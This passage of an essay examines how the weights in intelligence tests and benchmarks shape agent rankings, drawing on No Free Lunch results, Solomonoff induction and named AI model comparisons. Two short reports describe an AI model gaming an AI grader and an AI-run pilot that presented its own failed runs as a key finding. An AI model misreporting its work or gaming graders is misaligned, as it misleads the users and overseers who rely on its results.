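If one agent's lead is about the same in every environment, the weights hardly affect the ranking. Human test results partly fit this pattern, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Hernández-Orallo notes in *Is Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?* that IQ scores depend on the mix of tasks in the test, while *g*, the factor common to all the tasks, depends less on that mix. But Charles Spearman, who discovered *g*, found that the correlations between tests were weaker among more able people, averaging 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a normal one. If machines followed the same pattern, the choice of weights would matter more as AI improved.

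Hernández-Orallo used very simple programs to test whether scores on different tasks correlate more strongly among abler agents. Each program moves along a ring of cells that follows one of 256 rules, with each rule counting as a separate task, and earns more reward when more of the cells near it contain a 1. The correlation was slightly stronger among the abler programs. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to rely on a proxy, although these programs have little in common with current AI systems.

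*CogGym* (2026), a large collection of published psychology experiments for comparing human and machine judgments, offers more recent evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to match people's answers in the same experiments, so new weights on the experiments could raise or lower both scores a good deal while changing the gap between them much less. *CogGym* accordingly describes the order of frontier models as more stable than their scores. But if two models are almost level, their order will depend on the few experiments where they differ.

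### Why a constant factor is not enough

The invariance theorem guarantees a weaker kind of closeness. Changing the reference machine changes each weight by a factor of at most 2^c, where c is the theorem's constant, so

2^(−c) · score ≤ score′ ≤ 2^c · score.

These inequalities limit how much each score can change, but they don't preserve the order of agents, because one agent's score may rise while another's falls. An agent is guaranteed to stay ahead only if its score is more than 2^c · 2^c = 4^c times its rival's, which is over a million times for c = 10.

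The same thing happens with H and S. When the weights change from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the largest change is the sevenfold increase for prediction, so every weight in each set is at least a seventh of its counterpart in the other. Both agents' scores stay well within a factor of seven of their original values, yet their order reverses. For this bound alone to guarantee that H stays ahead, H would need to start with 49 times S's score, and it starts with less than 1.5 times.

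A constant factor also gives a bound on the distance d. Suppose both sets of weights add up to 1 and every environment keeps at least a fraction α of its weight. Then at most 1 − α of the total can move, so d ≤ 1 − α. For this bound to guarantee H's lead of 0.25, α must be above 0.875. If weights can halve, which is the effect of one extra bit, the bound allows the gap to change by as much as 1, so it cannot guarantee any lead, since no agent can lead by more than 1.

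This is how AIXI can rank first on one reference machine and score almost zero on another, even though program lengths on the two machines differ by at most a constant.

### Tuning to a proxy

A proxy usually does better than the bounds guarantee, as long as nobody designed the agents for the test. Such agents have no particular reason to be strong in the environments that the test overweights, so some of the errors cancel. When developers tune a system to a test, the errors no longer cancel, because their effort raises the score most where the test's weights are high, including where they are too high.

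Suppose a developer wants to improve S on a test with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and can make a change that raises its value in navigation by 0.1 but lowers its value in prediction by 0.2. Each such change raises the test score by 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. After four changes, S has values of 0.9, 0 and 0.5, and its test score has risen from 0.53 to 0.77. If the weights that matter are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, its true score has fallen from 0.71 to 0.23.

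The second bound still holds if we treat S before and after tuning as two agents. A gain of more than 2d on the proxy guarantees some real gain. If the weights that matter were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so that d = 0.1, the test gain of 0.24 would guarantee a real gain of at least 0.04, and the actual gain would be 0.12. Tuning to a close proxy therefore still helps, though in this example the real gain is only half the test gain.

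The same problem can arise even if no one deliberately tunes a system to a test. If a company trains a hundred versions of a model and releases the one with the best score, it will tend to pick a version that is strong on tasks that the test gives too much weight.

Developers sometimes train AI models for particular benchmarks, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare to teaching a student to the SAT. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) points out that a student who passes the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, because the abilities needed to pass also help in the job. The exam covers only a small part of what lawyers do, but it works as a proxy because people's performance on the exam is correlated with their performance in the job. The two need not be correlated in a machine. For instance, the small model trained only on ARC data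 did far worse on ARC's second version than on its first.

Tuning can also go wrong within a single task if the grader's judgment is only a proxy. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

### Two AI models on different tests

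Recent comparisons of AI models show how much a ranking can depend on the mix of tasks. They don't directly test human priors against physical ones, and the tests also differ in how they score answers and set up the models.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on this index (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). Epoch also graded both models' work by hand on tasks from its own work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

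The work tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong and colleagues found in October that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on open-ended work that needs judgment. In a pilot experiment, for example, the earlier GPT-6 Astra gave the models so little room to respond that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Benchmarks often leave out open-ended work because it is hard to grade, so an index built from benchmarks probably gives that work too little weight.

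The October results differed from the index in the same direction. GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index at the time, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but the two models tied at 65% on the work tasks. Both times, the Claude model did better against its rival on Epoch's work tasks than on the index. This suggests that the mix of tasks matters and the gap isn't just luck, although the October test had only 11 tasks. We can't apply the bounds to these figures because the index isn't an average of values between 0 and 1. For instance, Epoch AI puts the 2025 model o3 at about 147, with a 90% interval from 145 to 149.

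Astra outscores Fable on other tests. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and Fable 57.5. People chose the test's ten household and industrial tasks, which include loading a washing machine, so the test may not be a step toward the physical prior even though the robot has to walk and grasp things.

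Astra also leads by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). But Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model. If all tasks count equally, the distance between these two sets of weights is 9/122, or about 0.074, so including the missing tasks could change Fable's score by up to 7.4 points, which is more than Astra's lead. To catch up, though, Fable would have to average about 75 points more on those nine than on the rest, which is very unlikely.

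A single test can hide similar differences. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested 23 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, each on the same 77 everyday digital tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first with 42 passes each, four more than GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra tied for first on customized deliverables, with a pass rate of 77%. By the second bound, a four-pass lead survives if less than two tasks' worth of weight is moved, but moving more might erase it.

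Some test designers argue openly about the weights. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize tests that choose fields by their share of the economy in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their test, GDPx, covers 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on it despite doing badly at software engineering, so a company that mainly wants a model for programming might sensibly choose another one.

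### Questions that are easy for people

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from Google that weights tasks by how easy they are for people. Most people can answer its 544 questions without special knowledge. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

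The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit only for consistent success across repeated tries and all four variants, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. The mix of questions was the same, so the wider spread comes from the stricter definition of success. Two tests with identical weights can therefore score the same agents differently.

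Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so a model's score depends heavily on how much weight the exam gives to pictures. The models would look more reliable on an exam with only written questions and less reliable on one with more pictures. Neither version would measure how often such pictures occur in the physical world. Many of the pictures also depend on human conventions, as in a question about the colors of the letters in a neon sign.

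Each original question had to be easy for people, and at least one of five AI models had to get it wrong in four tries. The second requirement selects against AI in general, and most of all against those five models, because one model's chance mistake could qualify a question. A newer model may therefore beat them on this exam by more than it would on a random sample of questions that people find easy. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more everyday questions that today's models get wrong, which would extend the same selection to newer models.

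## Whether a good fit with the world makes human priors less arbitrary

Two sets of weights can rank agents in the same order even if nobody can justify either of them. People who call the human prior arbitrary may be making any of three charges:

- Equivalence: averaged equally over all possible problems, no agent does better than any other, so there is no basis for favoring one.
- Multiplicity: if we drop the equal average, many structured priors remain, and nothing singles out the human one.
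- Circularity: any reason for choosing among them rests on past experience, and relying on past experience already takes a prior.

A good fit with the physical world helps mainly against the charge of multiplicity. Nearly any unequal weights answer the charge of equivalence, even weights that fit the world badly. Fit rules out many rival priors, such as one that puts all its weight on tic-tac-toe, but it leaves many others. Suppose environments differ in ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 kinds. A prior that gets the frequency of each feature right can still vary in 1,013 independent ways, because those frequencies don't settle how often features occur together. The comparisons of human assumptions with the world, such as those of edge angles, also cover one feature at a time. Fit doesn't answer the charge of circularity, because the evidence for it is itself past experience.

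### What the equal average assumes

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use a simple example to illustrate the charge that all learning methods are equivalent. On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the days before. If all eight possible histories are weighted equally, someone who expects good oatmeal after two good days does as well on average as someone who expects bad oatmeal.

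But equal weights make the third day as likely to be good as bad, whatever happened on the first two. The tie follows from assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore argue that the equal average assumes learning is impossible rather than showing that it is. They cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who considers this prior strongly biased. Extended to infinite sequences, it gives probability 1 to those that no computer program could generate.

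Wolpert argued in 1996 that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another must show that the true weights on problems favor it, since as many sets of weights favor its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this argument counts all sets of weights equally, which needs as much justification as counting all problems equally. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the objective probability of a learning situation. A measure of intelligence can avoid this second doubt, because its weights can express what the testers want to measure instead of how likely each problem is.

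A weaker result holds without equal weights. For any method that goes mechanically from data to conclusions, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Every such method therefore has a bias, which is where the charge of multiplicity starts.

### A ladder of predictors

Chollet drew a stronger conclusion from the No Free Lunch theorem in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, two years before he proposed ARC. He wrote that the theorem establishes as a fact that general intelligence doesn't exist, since no algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems. He argued that humans are specialized in being human, just as an octopus is specialized in being an octopus.

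Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts the theorem but thinks it has little bearing on our world, which doesn't present all possible problems equally often. Among the problems it does present, some predictors cope with more than others. He orders four ways of predicting a series of coin flips from the least general to the most:

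1. Always give heads a probability of 73%.
2. Use Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2).
3. Predict as a human does, noticing patterns in the order of the flips, such as HTTHTTHTT.
4. Use Solomonoff induction, which can learn any sequence that a short program generates.

Laplace's rule comes from assuming that the coin has some fixed tendency to land heads and that every tendency from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the sequence HHTH, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first flip, 2/3 after one head, and 3/4 after two, which leaves 1/4 for tails. After the tail, it gives heads 3/5. The rule's probability for the whole sequence is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. Someone who always gives heads 50% would give this sequence a probability of 1/16, and someone who always gives heads 73% would give it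 about 1/10, so the rule does worse than both.

Learning takes a few more flips to pay off. The next table gives the probabilities for three sequences of eight flips.

| Sequence | Always 50% | Always 73% heads | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHHHHHHH | 0.0039 | 0.081 | 0.111 |
| TTTTTTTT | 0.0039 | 0.00003 | 0.111 |
| HTHTHTHT | 0.0039 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 |

There are 256 sequences of eight flips, and each predictor's probabilities for them add up to 1, so giving one sequence a higher probability means giving others a lower one. Always saying 50% gives every sequence a probability of 1/256. Laplace's rule gives 74 of them more than that and the other 182 less, so if all sequences counted equally, always saying 50% would beat the rule more often than not. Yudkowsky says his ordering holds only relative to "the low-entropy universe we actually live in", meaning a universe full of patterns.

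Some of the ordering holds without that assumption, though. Let C be the number of sequences of n flips with exactly M heads. Laplace's rule gives each of them a probability of 1/((n + 1)C). A fixed guess also gives these sequences equal probabilities, so it can't give any of them more than 1/C. Whatever sequence comes up, the rule's probability is at least 1/(n + 1) times that of any fixed guess. Over 200 flips, the rule's probability can therefore be smaller by a factor of 201 at most. But if all 200 flips are tails, the fixed guess of 73% gives a probability smaller than the rule's by a factor of more than 2³⁷⁰.

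Sterkenburg (2026) gives the general version in *Solomonoff induction*. If a predictor is a weighted mixture of other predictors, its loss on any sequence exceeds that of a member with weight w by at most log(1/w). A member with a weight of 1/1,000 can outperform the mixture by at most about 10 bits, however long the sequence. Adding new patterns to a predictor's repertoire therefore adds little loss in any world and can prevent much larger losses in worlds where those patterns occur. This answers the charge of equivalence without a prior over worlds.

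It doesn't show which patterns to add. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a way, which Sterkenburg simplifies, to construct a sequence that defeats any given computable predictor. At each step, the next outcome is one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. For Laplace's rule, choosing heads whenever the two outcomes are tied produces HTHTHT and so on forever. A person soon sees the pattern, while the rule never gives the next outcome a probability above 50%. But the same method works against any program that predicts as people do, and another program could predict the resulting sequence perfectly. No computable predictor can be at the top of the ladder, and Solomonoff induction is there only because it isn't computable.

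Predictors also form many ladders, not just one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report two kinds of result by the philosopher Gordon Belot about computable predictors. For any predictor, there is another that does well everywhere the first one does and in other situations too, and an "evil twin" that does well only in situations where the first does not. Suppose some creature notices everything that Laplace's rule can learn, plus patterns that people miss, but misses the pattern in HTTHTTHTT. Like humans, it ranks above the rule, but to rank it against humans we have to decide how much each pattern matters. Yudkowsky decides this by what the real universe is likely to produce, so he needs a rough physical prior to answer the multiplicity objection. He has no separate answer to circularity, because what he knows about the universe comes from experience.

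Yudkowsky's most useful point for the human prior is that learners can start with the same assumption but differ in how firmly they hold it. He contrasts a fixed guess that a coin has a 73% chance of landing heads with a version of Laplace's rule that starts at 73% as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the fixed guess never improves, while the rule's estimate falls to about 13% after 1,000 flips. Yudkowsky thinks the part of the human brain that controls movement could work in either way. A learner that can revise its assumptions doesn't need a perfect fit with the world at the start. But someone has to change the weights in a test if they are wrong, so a poor fit does more lasting harm in a measure than in such a learner.

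### Learning anything, given enough time

The same dispute resumed in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialized and that its generality is "simply an illusion". As one example, he said people play chess badly because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves.

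Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in the distribution it learns from. But he argued that the human brain, like large AI models, is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. In theory, such a system can learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

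The qualification about time and memory removes most of what a measure of intelligence is supposed to detect. Suppose a task's solution is a program of 100 bits. A learner with no assumptions that tests a billion programs a second needs about 40 trillion years to try them all. If another learner's assumptions already fix 80 of those bits, only about a million programs remain, and it needs a thousandth of a second. Both can learn the task given enough time. All universal learners tie by that standard, so Hassabis's defense of generality also makes them equivalent. His defense does answer the suggestion that people could never learn some computable tasks, even in principle, but it doesn't address efficiency, which is what Chollet's 2019 measure is about.

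In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors set out the opposing case more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say people argue in a circle when they define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the model of it. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that plays far better isn't hard to write. They reply to Hassabis that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

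That is true, but the fraction looks tiny because the argument counts every possible function equally. The ring of ten lamps had 1,024^1,024 possible rules, almost all of them patternless. No physical system could represent more than a minute fraction of such rules, so the size of the fraction is little evidence about humans in particular. How much of what matters falls inside that fraction depends on how much weight each function gets. The chess examples also depend on weighting. LeCun puts weight on playing the game and Hassabis on inventing it, and people do much better at inventing it.

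Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that an agent with finite energy has almost none for each task if it spreads that energy over infinitely many. But an agent can give some tasks more energy than others, just as a measure can give some tasks more weight, and what the agent learns on one task can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues note that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, although it can also hurt when they compete.

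They propose that AI research aim instead for a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks beyond human abilities. They would measure such a system by how fast it learns. They exclude useless tasks but leave open what makes a task useful, a question they consider largely separate from their argument.

A measure of adaptability, though, can't be separated from a definition of usefulness. Suppose agent A needs one day to learn to fold laundry and nine days to learn to predict how proteins fold, while agent B needs six days and two days. If the tasks count equally, B is faster, with an average of four days against A's five. If laundry has a weight of 0.8 and protein prediction 0.2, A is faster, with 2.6 days against 5.2. The definition of usefulness sets these weights, so it determines which agent counts as more adaptable. Replacing performance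 with learning speed may well improve the values in the weighted sum, but the charge of multiplicity applies to the weights, which are still unspecified.

### Why past success can't certify a prior

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that past success can't be the ultimate justification for a structured prior, because the No Free Lunch argument applies to learned priors too. Keeping the priors that have worked is one natural way to choose among them, and human priors look excellent by that standard because they have survived a very long period of natural selection.

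For example, if a problem assigns 0 or 1 to each of two points, there are four possible problems, and 4³ = 64 possible histories of three problems in a row. If the first two problems both assign 1 to both points, four histories remain, one for each possible third problem. When all histories have equal weight, each possible third problem has a probability of 1/4, the same as at the start. In general, one can number the possible problems and treat "which problem comes next?" as a function to learn. The original counting argument then applies to that function unchanged, however many problems the learner has seen.

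Ebtekar and colleagues' toy model of evolution, in which a creature survives each day only if it returns the number it receives, makes the difficulty more concrete. Suppose that one in a thousand of the first generation computes f₁(x) = x, and the rest are spread evenly over all functions from the integers 0–18 to themselves. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. All the f₁ creatures survive, but only one in 19³ = 6,859 of the others does. The f₁ creatures then make up 87% of the population, and 88% of the population survives a fourth day on which the number is 0. A slight initial bias toward f₁ is enough for selection to produce a population that generalizes well.

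If we replace the f₁ creatures with an equal number that compute f₂, the contrived polynomial that also returns 4, 8 and 11 correctly, the same number of creatures survive the first three days. But f₂ returns 9 when it receives 0, so more than 99% of them die on the fourth day. Until that morning the two populations have identical records, so a biologist could not tell from the records that the first has the better prior. If he preferred it, he would be relying on a prior of his own.

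David Hume raised this problem in the 18th century when he pointed out that we can't use past experience to prove that the future will resemble the past without already assuming that it will. Nelson Goodman added in the 1950s that the future could resemble the past in many different respects, and we can't tell from past experience which one is right. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) traces the wider lesson of No Free Lunch back to these two arguments. It warns against hoping that a better procedure for choosing assumptions will solve the problem, because that procedure rests on assumptions too. Even *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), a defense of Solomonoff's approach, grants that it is circular to trust induction because it has worked before. Its reply to No Free Lunch is that the world is clearly full of structure and that the theorems' bleak view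 of learning contradicts our experience. Most people would agree with this reply, but it also relies on experience to justify induction.

Ebtekar and colleagues try to avoid the circularity with their guarantee that no predictor we could realistically have built would do much better than theirs. This lets them tell f₁ from f₂ without relying on either function's record. We can easily write a program that settles on f₁ after seeing only that 4 maps to 4. But a program that picks f₂ before seeing all three examples would need the information in those examples built in, and we had no way to get it in advance.

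The same reasoning applies to evolution, which began with a bias toward simple molecular machinery. Selection added information to organisms' genes, so each generation started with more of it than the last. Human priors are part of what we start with, so predicting with them isn't arbitrary for us. But every species could defend its own priors this way. A creature with f₂ already in its genes would find f₂ as accessible as we find f₁. Ebtekar and colleagues' answer to circularity therefore justifies humans in using human priors, but not a tester in scoring other agents by them.

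Critics doubt how much Solomonoff induction achieves even for prediction. When they object that its predictions depend on the reference machine, supporters reply that predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate. Supporters also point to computable approximations when critics object that the predictions can't be computed. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows that these replies are incompatible, because the approximations don't always converge.

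Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some suitably chosen machine, so the advice to approximate it doesn't rule any of them out. He also questions what simplicity contributes. The ideal predictor converges on the right answers because it gives every computable possibility some weight, and it would still converge if it didn't favor simple ones. The assumption that nature is computable is also hard to evaluate. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that as far as he knows nature isn't "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

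Ebtekar and colleagues' vantage point determines which machine to use, but it doesn't make the predictor computable. Putnam's recipe will always produce some sequence that a brain or a working AI model fails to predict, because both are computable. Sterkenburg concludes that, in practice, we should find out each learner's bias and which kinds of data suit it. For human priors, that means studying where they fit the world and where they don't, without expecting the fit to prove them right.

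### Checking human assumptions with human science

The studies of fit also face a charge of circularity, because people built the cameras, chose the scenes and devised the statistics. If physics too is a product of human minds, comparing human assumptions with the physical world may only compare those assumptions with themselves. Goldfeder and colleagues raise a related worry when they say people feel their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

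The best evidence against this objection is that science often contradicts what people assume, as with the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. If science only reflected our assumptions, it could not have corrected them. It has also revealed some of our blind spots. We know that people can't navigate by echoes as bats do, and chess programs have shown how much even the best players miss.

Scientific corrections of intuition show that science is partly independent of it, but an error that affects both would stay hidden. Scientists also rely on induction, so their corrections can't justify induction itself.

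Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a way to make the problem more manageable, based on the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that Hume made a logical slip. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone's having a mother doesn't mean that everyone has the same mother. If the assumptions are local, we can test them separately. The comparison of people's judgments of edges with photographs assumes that the camera records angles correctly, but not that people judge them correctly. We can check the camera with a ruler, and the ruler in some other way.

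Each check brings in further assumptions, so the circularity becomes a regress. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds this less troubling than resting everything on one enormous, untestable assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think that settles the matter, but they find the local picture much closer to how researchers work.

They use it to explain how learning theory can provide any justification at all. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that represents the user's assumptions. Given the model, one can prove that some methods are better than others. For instance, cross-validation is more sensible than choosing the method that did worst on the held-back data, although the two perform equally well on Wolpert's equal average. In a 2025 paper, Sterkenburg defends Occam's razor on similar grounds, without assuming that the truth is simple, though Dominitz and Manski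 find its broader relevance to decisions unclear.

A human-weighted test can have the same kind of justification. Once the weights are stated, which agent scores higher is a matter of fact. The weights remain an assumption, but a tester who states them can defend them one at a time. For example, the tester might defend the weight on solid objects by pointing out how much of the world consists of them, and admit that the weight on colored-grid puzzles was chosen for convenience. This makes the human prior no less justified than the assumptions behind any other measurement, though it doesn't end the regress.

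### Doing without a single scale

All these answers assume that we want one number for each agent. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a disagreement about whether one number makes sense. Realists believe that intelligence is a single capacity and that we can rank very different systems by how much of it they have. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent in a particular environment, and that no common standard applies to them all. Oldenburg and colleagues treat Legg and Hutter's weighted sum as a realist idea because adding values from different environments assumes that those values are comparable.

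Pluralists give the example of the desert ant, which calculates its way home from the distances and directions it has traveled. This works very well on featureless ground, but an animal in a forest full of obstacles would do far better navigating by landmarks. A realist would say that both methods solve the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that human observers invented this shared problem, and that the ant and the forest animal face different problems because they are different agents in different places.

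If pluralists are right, they escape the charge of equivalence because they don't average over environments. They also partly escape the charge of multiplicity because they don't need one set of weights for everything, but each test still covers many cases. A test of desert navigation has to mix short and long trips, and the mixture can affect which ant does best. Pluralism doesn't remove circularity either, because a test designer still has to assume that the trips in the test resemble future ones.

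Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists might instead compare narrower properties, such as how efficient an agent is or how dangerous it is to others.

The stronger pluralist claim, that comparison is impossible, doesn't follow from the difficulty of choosing weights. We can put two animals in the same desert and see which gets home, then do the same in a forest, but we have no agreed way to combine the two results. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for intermediate positions. For example, someone might believe in a single capacity but use separate tests because nobody can yet measure it directly.

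In the opening example, a tester of this kind would report that H scores 0.9 on navigation among objects and 0.4 on predicting a program's output, while S scores 0.5 and 0.8. Someone who needs an agent to navigate a warehouse could then pick H, and someone who needs to predict the output of programs could pick S. Neither has to know which agent is more intelligent, but each still has to weight the two skills by what the job involves.
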